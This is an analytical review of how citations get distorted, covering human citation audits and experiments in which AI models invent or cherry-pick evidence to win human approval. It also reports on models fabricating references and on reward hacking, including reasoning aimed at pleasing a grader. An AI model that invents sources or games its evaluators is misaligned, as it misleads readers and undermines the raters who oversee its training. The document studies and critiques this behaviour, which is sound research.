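A further correction, because the first citations were probably free of misprints, lowers the estimate to 17%. Simkin and Roychowdhury summarised the result as about 20%. Their fuller study of twelve well-known physics papers, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

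Critics objected that some misprints are more likely than others, so people may repeat them by chance. The first paper had put the probability of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000. That is far too low, because there are only 36 ways to get exactly one digit of a four-digit page number wrong. In the fuller study, Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for about 50 likely misprints. If each were equally likely, chance would produce about four copies of any one of them among 196 misprints, but one appeared 78 times. Some repeats also came from authors copying their own mistakes, and adjusting for those raises the 23% to 29%. They also checked 88 of the misprints against the published articles and found that 16 were errors in the citation database.

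Copying a reference does not prove that someone hasn't read the paper, because a physicist might read it and then copy its details from a reference list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare but admitted that they could not prove it. They also counted as a "reader" anyone who took the details from a reliable database, even if that person had not read the paper. So the true share of readers could be higher or lower than 20%.

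The sample is also unusual. In their later paper *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledged that authors whose citations contain misprints are less likely to have read the source than citing authors in general, and adjusted their calculation. They also had to use famous papers, because misprints in citations to other papers are too rare to study. Many physicists would know what those famous papers say from textbooks and lectures, so an author who copied the reference may still have described the result correctly. Simkin and Roychowdhury didn't check whether the copied references supported the claims.

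Their evidence for widespread copying is therefore much better than their evidence for widespread failure to read. Copying can still contribute to distortion, because an author who takes references from a review may also adopt its choice of evidence. In Greenberg's network, such an author would have left out the critical papers without knowing they existed.

### The phantom reference

Human authors have also repeatedly cited a work that does not exist, apparently without anyone intending to deceive. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. He could not find the article because Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, report that the citation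 database Web of Science listed 398 citations to the nonexistent article.

Nearly 90% of the citations of the invented reference were in conference papers, and Elsevier had published nearly two thirds of those in its Procedia series. Harzing, a management scholar, eventually found a template that conference authors were supposed to type over. It ended with the invented reference, and some authors had apparently left it in. Papers containing the reference made up less than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers, but that was enough to make a nonexistent article look influential. According to Harzing's index of her posts, *18 pages tagged “academic referencing”*, the total had passed 500 by late 2019.

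Leftover text doesn't explain every case. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers that cited the phantom reference. Three listed it but never cited it in the text, and one did not contain it. The other eight cited it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Across the papers she looked at, these subjects included semiconductors and blood pressure. She guesses that a bug in the publisher's software was partly responsible, and that numbered references hid the problem. A reader who sees only "[1]" after a claim about blood pressure has no reason to suspect that it refers to an article about writing.

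The phantom reference shows that a nonexistent source can get past authors and editors even when nobody invented it to support a claim. But it is a misleading precedent for how easily AI's fabricated references can be found. Every copy of the phantom had nearly the same wording, so once Kroonenberg had discovered the problem, a single database search could find hundreds of them. When a language model guesses, it may produce a different reference each time, just as one gave different birthdays when Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday, and a checker then has to look up each reference separately.

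### Are individuals the cause?

If a few careless scholars made most of the errors, we would expect some papers to be full of them and most to be nearly clean. We cannot check this from the published averages, because an error rate of 17% could arise if every author got about one citation in six wrong or if one author in six got every citation wrong. Baethge and Jergas planned to report how many articles contained at least one error, but too few audits gave that figure. They found that error rates were similar in surgical and non-surgical fields and only slightly lower in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often a journal is cited. These findings, together with the lack of change since the 1980s, suggest that ordinary working habits produce many of the errors.

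Respondents to the survey by Wakeling and colleagues mostly offered explanations of this kind. They described authors who cite papers after reading only the abstract or title, and an academic culture that rewards quantity. Many believed that "most of the time people are doing their best". These are opinions from people who did not see the citing papers being written, but some of the survey's figures fit them. Respondents judged 83% of citations to central elements of the cited paper appropriate, but only 39% of citations to background elements. We would expect this gap if authors take less care over details they consider unimportant. A scholar trying to mislead would have more reason to distort the main findings.

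Selective citation can also happen without any decision to hide evidence, although it looks more deliberate because it usually favours the author's case. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives an example from her own work. In talks on children's language problems, she regularly cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence. For a year or two, she left out a fourth, published in 2005, that had very different results. She knew its findings well and had collaborated with its authors, but she noticed the omission only when she came to write a review. Someone auditing those talks would have seen the same pattern if she had deliberately suppressed the study.

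The same uncertainty affects Greenberg's case. The laboratory that produced the four supportive papers had also published two of the critical ones, so it must have known about them. It never cited one of the two in its later work on beta amyloid, although it cited other papers with data 104 times. That is suspicious, but Greenberg points out that authors seldom return to negative results, perhaps because there is little more to say about them. Authors elsewhere may never have learned of the critical data, because no review article mentioned them. He suggests that the belief may have spread as an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to accept the prevailing view over their own knowledge. Journals and funders make this worse by favouring positive results and strong hypotheses, preferences that resemble the selection pressures in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

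Errors also tend to go uncorrected, even when the cited author notices them. In the survey, 46% of authors said they had seen inappropriate citations of their own work and never acted on them, and only 11% had taken action. Several pointed out that scholars gain from being cited, so they have little reason to complain.

Calling citation distortion "individual" therefore describes who writes bad citations but doesn't adequately explain why they are common. Authors share reviews, reference lists and templates, which can lead many of them to make the same error. Wakeling and colleagues cite an extreme example from Stang and colleagues, who studied citations of a commentary criticising a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. In 98% of indirect quotations, the citing authors presented the commentary as support for using the scale. The case is unusual, but it shows that correlated errors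 are not unique to AI. Any difference must be in how common these errors are, how far they spread and how easily someone can trace them to their origin.

This kind of sharing also weakens the case for treating a misspelt reference as a warning that the source was misread. The audits described here did not test whether people who misspell references also misread sources, and an author who copies a correctly spelt reference from a misleading review leaves no misspelling to notice.

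## Training experiments on whether approval produces false evidence

Audits of human papers can only partly establish what causes distortion, because nobody can rerun a scholar's career under different incentives. AI researchers can train the same model in different ways and compare what it writes, which could in principle settle whether selection for approval produces false evidence. But the best-known experiment has a serious flaw, and a more recent one on citations did not vary what the training rewarded.

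### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. In one of their two tasks, a model answered questions about stories and articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model chose between one right and one wrong answer and argued for its choice, often by quoting the text. In the other task, the model wrote short Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem.

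The researchers first trained the models to imitate good answers and then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of text and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs only for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

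Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had the whole text but only three minutes per question, far too little time to read it. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after reinforcement learning.

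| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On these questions, false approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. Evaluators spent at least as much time checking after training as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from after reinforcement learning than on the earlier ones.

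The evaluators' comments help explain why they approved wrong answers. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the later version defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with supposed quotations full of figures for the British and Australian economies. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could have checked the article, but confirming that a quotation appears nowhere in a long article takes much longer than reading the quotation.

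The models also cherry-picked quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in one of the stories, are robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story in support. An evaluator noticed that the earlier version's quotation did not support its answer, but accepted the later version's quotations. Looking up the quotations would not have helped much, because the words were in the story.

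These are examples, and Wen and colleagues did not report how often either version invented or cherry-picked evidence. The later version's arguments were also more consistent, and its logical mistakes were harder to spot. The 24-point rise therefore measures how much more convincing whole arguments became, and an unknown part of it came from false or selective evidence.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with correctness as the reward and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded the model for choosing the right answer and not for explaining it well. Because the reward itself changed, the comparison supports the idea that rewarding a model for seeming right produces more convincing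 errors than rewarding it for being right. But this applies to real systems only if the original rewards resembled the ones developers use.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the earlier paper's evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to extend the experiment, but while rerunning its code they found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the text. The models therefore could not check whether the answer was right or whether a quotation was genuine.

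The model in training received little more, because the code cut each text off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86–88% of the cut texts as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, but it can still raise its score by arguing well for a guess, which seems to be what happened. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns, the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

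Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original set-up and again found that the reward model's scores rose but accuracy did not. They then gave the full text to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a model that could read longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model give its reasons before its answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

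The new instructions also marked the verified quotations and told the reward model not to trust the rest. Under the original set-up, an invented quotation could raise the reward as much as a real one. The repaired experiment therefore removed several incentives for false evidence at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

Chandna and colleagues tried to separate the effects by going back to the cut texts and again hiding the text from the reward model, while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the missing text clearly matters a great deal. But the pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern. They had too little computing time to find out which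 of the other two changes mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long source either. Wen also pointed out that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that the published paper had not explained the restriction. Readers could not have worked out the design from the table in the paper's appendix, which omits the text from the reward model's inputs but also from those of the model in training, which did receive part of it.

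I think both sides are partly right.

The experiment is a poor test of ordinary training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the question's source. It is less artificial as a representation of how people grade evidence. GopherCite's reward model had no access to the rest of the document either, although GopherCite itself could read the retrieved pages and could not invent quotations. Wen and colleagues' result suggests only that a model may learn to produce convincing false evidence when it can't find the answer and the scorer can't check the source.

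In the repaired experiment, Chandna and colleagues did not show the new answers to people. The model was 72% accurate after training, but its remaining wrong answers may have become more convincing. Suppose that readers approve 45% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept about 230 wrong ones before training (45% of 510) and 196 afterwards (70% of 280). Readers would accept fewer wrong answers in total, even though they had become worse at recognising them.

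Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they repaired only one of the three set-ups. They did not rerun the programming task, where they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with, but nobody has measured its effect on the 18-point rise. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They question how often it happens when developers train on verdicts from paid raters.

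### Invented references at successive stages of training

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could look at the source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied references to outside literature, which a reader has to look up. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. A model would be reward hacking if inventing sources earned it a high score for looking well sourced.

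Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but obscure works, and 100 had no correct source. The models had no search tool, so they had to write any references from memory.

The main analysis used twelve checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), four from each of three model series. Two of the series were Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both post-trained with a recipe called Tülu 3. The third was OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The four checkpoints in each series were the base model, the model after imitation training, the model after preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and the final release.

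Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. One prompt contained only the question. Another asked for at least two academic citations, and a third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The last asked for at least three detailed paragraphs and did not mention sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication.

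Asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. In base models, it lowered the share from 9% to under 1%. Asking post-trained models for a longer answer raised their share to only about 45%, so most of the increase came from the request for citations itself.

A model that cites nothing cannot fabricate a citation, so the low figures for base models are not a sign of honesty. The OLMo 2 base model cited something in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5. That model behaved like a post-trained one, with fabricated answers rising from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations, and Naboulsi could not explain why. With all fifteen checkpoints included, fabricated answers from post-trained models rose from 35% to 75%,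 almost the same increase as before.

Part of this increase is arithmetic. If each citation has a chance q of being fabricated, independently of the others, an answer with n citations has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)^n

of containing at least one fabrication. At q = 30%, that is 30% for one citation, 51% for two and 66% for three. Asking for at least two citations can therefore produce more fabricated answers even if each citation is as reliable as before. Naboulsi found that this explains a good part of the effect. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held fixed, the figure was 2.28. This is not a clean division between two causes, because the request itself changes how many citations the model gives.

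Instruction-following could explain these results without any reward for deception. The prompt asks for at least two citations, and a model that cannot supply suitable real ones can comply only by inventing some. In the prompt about uncertainty, a single sentence lowered the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32% across all twelve checkpoints. This fits the explanation because it shows that how often the models cited depended on their instructions.

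### The stage at which fabrication rises

If approval caused the fabrication, we would expect much of the increase to occur when training starts to use preferences. Naboulsi found that most of it occurred earlier. Compared with base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times as high after imitation training and 17 times as high after preference optimisation, and they did not rise further in the final release. At those ratios, a model that began with a 5% fabrication rate would reach about 35% after imitation training and 47% after preference optimisation.

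Imitation training can teach a model to fabricate references even if no one prefers fabricated ones. If most of the examples cite sources, the model learns to cite sources too, including on subjects where it has learned of none. The result also fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining alone leaves models unable to tell some real facts from plausible inventions. Post-training would then turn a model that rarely cites anything into one that often cites from incomplete memory.

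Approval may still play a part at this stage, because somebody has to choose the examples, as GopherCite's raters did. Preference optimisation also seems to have increased the number of citations per answer, which rose by about 60% at that step, averaged over the three series. Naboulsi's data are therefore consistent with approval playing a modest role, in which training on preferences leads models to cite more and some of the extra citations are invented.

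Naboulsi also tested a prediction, registered before collecting any answers, that post-training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure works. Naboulsi expected the temptation to fabricate to be greatest for these works. The prediction failed. Fabrication rose by a similar amount for well-known and obscure works in the twelve-checkpoint analysis, and slightly less for obscure works when Naboulsi added the other three checkpoints.

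The earlier null result was weak evidence by itself, because the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but collected 12, and noticed the shortfall only after seeing the result. The three extra checkpoints raised the chance of detection to 83%, so the second null result is more informative. It counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively when a question is hard, but less against approval as a general cause, because a scorer that rewards citations without checking them would reward an invented reference on any subject. Such a scorer might well produce the broad increase that Naboulsi found, but so might imitation or instruction-following.

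Naboulsi also built a simple scorer to see whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained answers. It used four surface features: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It did not check whether the works existed. Across 3,600 pairs of answers from the OLMo 2 base model and final release, it scored the final release higher 86% of the time.

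Nearly all of that advantage came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure fell to 52%, where 50% would mean no preference, and most of these comparisons were ties. The result shows that a scorer that rewards citation counts would favour models that fabricate more, but it doesn't support the idea that polished author names and journal titles fool a careless scorer. Naboulsi's scorer was a stand-in that nobody had used to train these models, so the result doesn't show whether developers' reward models also reward citation counts.

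### Traces of fabrication inside a model

A developer may be able to detect a fabricated citation from the model's internal activity even if readers can't tell that it is false. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. A standard measure of a probe is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation above a randomly chosen real one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

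Naboulsi first trained a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model to separate true statements from false ones. It scored 0.947 on new statements of that kind but only 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from different questions. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that a probing method that scored 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did little better than chance on their own model. These results suggest that a detector built for one kind of falsehood may not work on another.

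The 0.886 figure is promising for developers, but it does not show that the model knew which references were false, and Naboulsi explicitly rejects that conclusion. The probe might have detected something that merely accompanies fabrication. A comparison with a rough measure of question difficulty suggested that difficulty did not explain the result, but the subject of the question might. Naboulsi's AI judge classified the legal citations it examined as real about twice as often as the medical ones, so a probe that recognised legal questions could have gained some accuracy that way. Naboulsi also lacked the computing power to run the planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model, and used a compressed copy of the smaller one.

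### How reliable the fabrication counts are

Naboulsi's percentages depend on an automated process for deciding which references were real. Software first searched five databases of papers and court decisions. An AI judge with web search then examined the citations that the databases had not confirmed. When Naboulsi checked 20 of the confirmed citations by hand, 8 were fabricated, so the judge re-examined most of the rest. The figures above include that correction. Without it, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 32% to 57%, a much smaller but still large rise.

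In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the process found about 78% of the fabricated ones, and about 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi labelled the whole sample alone, so we don't know how often another person would have disagreed. Partway through, the judge also became more likely to call a given citation fabricated. Most of Naboulsi's tests found no sign that this had affected some prompts more than others, though they could have missed a small difference. The comparisons between prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

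The study is a preprint by one author and covers only open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, so we can't infer from it how often the strongest commercial systems fabricate references, especially when they can search. Its main limitation as evidence about cause is that Naboulsi compared existing checkpoints without changing the reward.

The study also doesn't measure how often the models cited real works for claims those works did not support. Naboulsi had planned to count these citations and recorded none. But the judge was instructed not to assess whether a source supported the claim, and it could only label citations real, fabricated or unverifiable. The count would therefore have been zero however many unsupported citations the models had written.

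### How far approval explains each failure

There is good evidence that post-training makes open models fabricate more references when they write from memory, but much weaker evidence that approval is the reason. Most of the increase came with imitation training, and a model's willingness to follow instructions could explain why asking for citations had such a large effect. Approval probably contributes by encouraging models to cite more, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in the models that Naboulsi studied. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make invented evidence more convincing, at least when the scorer has no access to the source. It does not establish that reinforcement learning makes models invent evidence more often.

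There is less evidence that approval causes cherry-picking. Wen and colleagues gave examples of it but no counts, and their examples come from the part of the experiment that Chandna and colleagues criticised most heavily. *Machine Bullshit* reported an increase in paltering, but this is only indirect evidence, because a model can make true but misleading statements without citing anything. For now, the claim depends mainly on the theoretical argument that a scorer who sees only the chosen evidence cannot penalise omissions. I find that argument plausible, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

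Experiments that change the reward could test whether approval produces false evidence. Naboulsi describes one by Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which used 80 training tasks chosen because a model could exploit their scoring. The resulting model misbehaved well beyond those tasks, and 27% of episodes contained reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader. However, the researchers chose the scoring flaws deliberately and did not study citations. *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models* describes a design closer to what is needed, in which Llama 3.1 was trained on conversations about housing with three versions of the reward, for task success, less deception, or both.

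To test cherry-picking in a similar way, researchers could give a model all ten trials of the herbal tea and ask whether the tea lowers blood pressure. They would train one copy with a scorer that sees only the answer and the trials it cites, and another with a scorer that sees the answer and all ten trials. If approval causes cherry-picking, the first copy should learn to leave out the seven unfavourable trials more often than the second.

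## Experiments on how readers and raters respond to citations

How much raters' approval can distort citations depends on what raters notice when they compare answers. Readers of the finished answers must also judge them, usually without instructions, and may rely on the cues they use to spot a careless or partisan human author.

A cue can expose bad evidence only if it occurs more often with bad evidence than with good and readers react to it. Misspelt references met the first condition in the invented example of careless authors.

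Most experiments on AI answers measure only readers' reactions. None of those described here gave the same readers human and AI citations of known accuracy to test how well each cue separated accurate citations from inaccurate ones. The argument that a cue no longer indicates accuracy is therefore usually based on how AI systems produce citations.

### The number of references

A long reference list has been modest evidence of a human author's effort, because finding and reading references takes time, though authors can also copy one another's lists. An AI system with a search tool can add references with almost no effort. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, collected 2,848 answers to queries about politics, health and the environment. About 91% of them included citations, and those answers had nine on average.

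Users still seem to like long lists. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, describe a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as WebGPT's reward model, and added a term for citations:

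chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd)).

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two systems, d is the difference in their number of citations on a normalised scale, and β measures how much that difference matters. The estimate of β was 0.209, so if two systems are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in citations goes with a 55% chance of winning. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, so a one-unit lead in length goes with a 58% chance.

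Miroyan and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the citations supported the claims. They downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations, and a language model labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Contradictory citations had no significant effect, which may mean little if they were rare.

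Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Answers with many citations may also have covered more ground. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim differed only subtly from the source, and a user could easily miss the difference even after opening the page. Still, the result suggests that users' votes are a poor guide to whether citations support the claims.

Researchers seem harder to impress. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they defined as

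−Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Ten citations of one paper score 0, while two citations of each of five papers score about 2.3. An extra standard deviation of diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, but an extra standard deviation in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

These findings conflict less with Search Arena than they seem to. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of citations with diversity held constant, so answers with more citations mostly cited the same sources repeatedly. The researchers may have disliked the repetition. Miroyan and colleagues used a single count, which rises whether an answer cites a new source or repeats an old one.

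### Random and invented references

In both sets of comparisons, the better-cited answers may also have been better in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning citations at random. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses from a Google search based on the answer, while others got addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

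Ding's participants reported average trust of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance, but in Search Arena the number of citations did seem to matter. This may be because Ding's participants saw one answer at a time, while Search Arena's users saw two side by side, which makes a longer list of citations easier to notice. Raters usually compare answers side by side too.

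Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.268, leaving a net gain of 0.126 points over no citations. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings puts the standard error of that net gain at about 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the regression treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

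The apparent penalty for random citations is also doubtful. Participants saw the same screen whether the addresses were relevant or random unless they hovered, which they did on only about 10% of answers. To lower the overall average by 0.268, seeing a random address would have had to lower a rating by nearly three points. But participants who looked at random addresses still gave an average rating of 7.55, so without the penalty their average would have exceeded the maximum of 10. Much of the difference was therefore probably chance variation between the groups.

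*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides much better evidence that false references can raise trust. Li and Aral recruited a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The nine queries covered subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and other qualities. A randomly chosen group saw references with the answers, some genuine and others invented, broken or otherwise invalid. References increased trust, and their validity made no difference. We would expect this if most people reacted to the presence of a link without opening it.

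Li and Aral also presented identical text as either an AI answer or a traditional search result, and people trusted it less under the AI label. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to a direct comparison of humans and AI, but it compared AI answers with search results rather than with scholars' work. The study suggests that readers start out somewhat wary of AI answers, and that adding references makes them less wary even when the references are false.

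### How often readers look at the sources

In Ding's experiment, participants "checked" a citation by hovering over it to see the address, so the experiment did not measure what happens when people open a source. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. They trusted the checked answers less, but distrust may have led them to check. Looking at a random address did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

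People rarely open the sources in ordinary searches either. Fortune (2025) reported that Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. According to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, the participants made 68,879 searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. If each summary had nine links and readers were equally likely to choose any of them, they would open a given link about once in 900 visits.

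Other estimates are higher. The Decoder reports a smaller study in which users clicked links inside AI Overviews 7.4% of the time on desktops and 19% on phones. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey counted people rather than visits and relied on self-reports, so its figure isn't comparable with Pew's.

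Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. We can't attribute the whole gap to the summaries, because they appear more often for some kinds of search than others. When Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 queries through Google, AI answers appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of "navigational" searches, in which someone is looking for a particular website and so intends to click. People also read summaries and stopped there before AI Overviews existed. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier research finding that other kinds of summaries and snippets on search pages could reduce clicks.

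None of these studies measured how often readers of scholarly papers open the cited sources, so they don't show that people check AI citations less often than human ones. Quotation errors persist in medical journals, which suggests that readers of those papers don't check citations much either.

### Formatting and fluency

A tidy reference list used to suggest a careful author, but a language model can learn the format without learning whether the works exist. Miroyan and colleagues randomly displayed citations in either a standard style or the model provider's own style, and found no significant effect on votes. This is weak evidence that cosmetic differences don't sway users. But none of the displays contained deliberate formatting errors, so the experiment does not show how users would react to a sloppy reference.

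Hou and colleagues found some evidence that sloppy citation matters in a second set of 169 comparisons, judged by people with or studying for doctorates. In some answers, a numbered citation had no entry in the reference list, or an entry had no citation in the text. Each extra standard deviation of such mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. Mismatches are probably still a useful cue, since a reader can't check a citation that has no entry. However, all the answers came from the same two models, and the analysis did not adjust for which model wrote each one. If one model made more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the association would partly reflect those other faults. Hou and colleagues also didn't test whether answers with mismatches made more unsupported claims.

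Fluent prose suggests that a human author has understood the material, though a skilled writer can hide a weak grasp of it. No experiment described here varied fluency while keeping the evidence the same. Wen and colleagues' training made arguments more consistent, but it also changed the evidence.

### Confidence

Scholars who state a claim without hedging risk embarrassment if it is wrong, so their confidence is some evidence of what they know. This evidence is imperfect because partisans are confident too. A model does not face this risk, and Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward it for guessing when the answer is uncertain.

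Li and Aral tested how readers respond to displayed confidence by colouring parts of the AI answers. Some readers saw low-confidence text highlighted in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text highlighted in green. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answers, whether it indicated high or low confidence. No group saw green alone, so we can't tell how readers would respond to an answer marked as high-confidence throughout. Li and Aral also made the highlighting independent of the information in the answers, so we can't tell from their results whether a model's confidence helps readers find errors. The results also don't show how readers respond to confident wording, which is the cue a scholar's prose provides.

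### Familiar sources

Readers can infer from a citation of a well-known journal that editors and reviewers probably examined the cited work. This also holds when a model cites a real article, but the journal's reputation does not show whether the article supports the claim. A human author's good choice of sources may also suggest knowledge of the field, but that inference is weaker for a search tool, which can return articles from famous journals to anyone who enters the right search terms.

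After adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that Search Arena's users slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia (coefficient −0.071). Users therefore did not simply prefer the most established sources. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough. Users may have been judging how well the source suited the question, which is a sensible way to use citations. The analysis didn't test whether answers citing familiar sites were more accurate.

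### AI judges and altered references

Developers also use language models, called AI judges, to compare or grade answers in place of human raters. Early studies found that these judges shared some human weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that AI judges could rate longer answers higher even when these were less clear or accurate. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for "authority bias" by adding quotations from famous people and references to books and websites. A survey of such research, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), listed a preference for authoritative-looking answers among the biases common to all AI judges.

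Hou and colleagues ran a more specific test, using four open models as judges, none of which could look up the sources. They took pairs of answers and altered the reference list of one answer in each pair, but not its text. When they shuffled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, all four judges became less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that each title had another reference's link, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was significant for just two judges. The judges therefore reacted much less to intact links that led to the wrong source than to visible damage.

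Even the reaction to wrong years may not reflect concern for accuracy, because incorrect past years hurt an answer more than impossible future ones did. A preference for recent work could explain this. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that AI judges favoured answers labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled 1950. But when Hou and colleagues analysed the researchers' comparisons, they found no significant preference for newer citations among the same four judges, so the explanation is uncertain.

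*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on individual claims instead of pairs of answers. Each true or false claim appeared both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points, depending on the model. The prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference.

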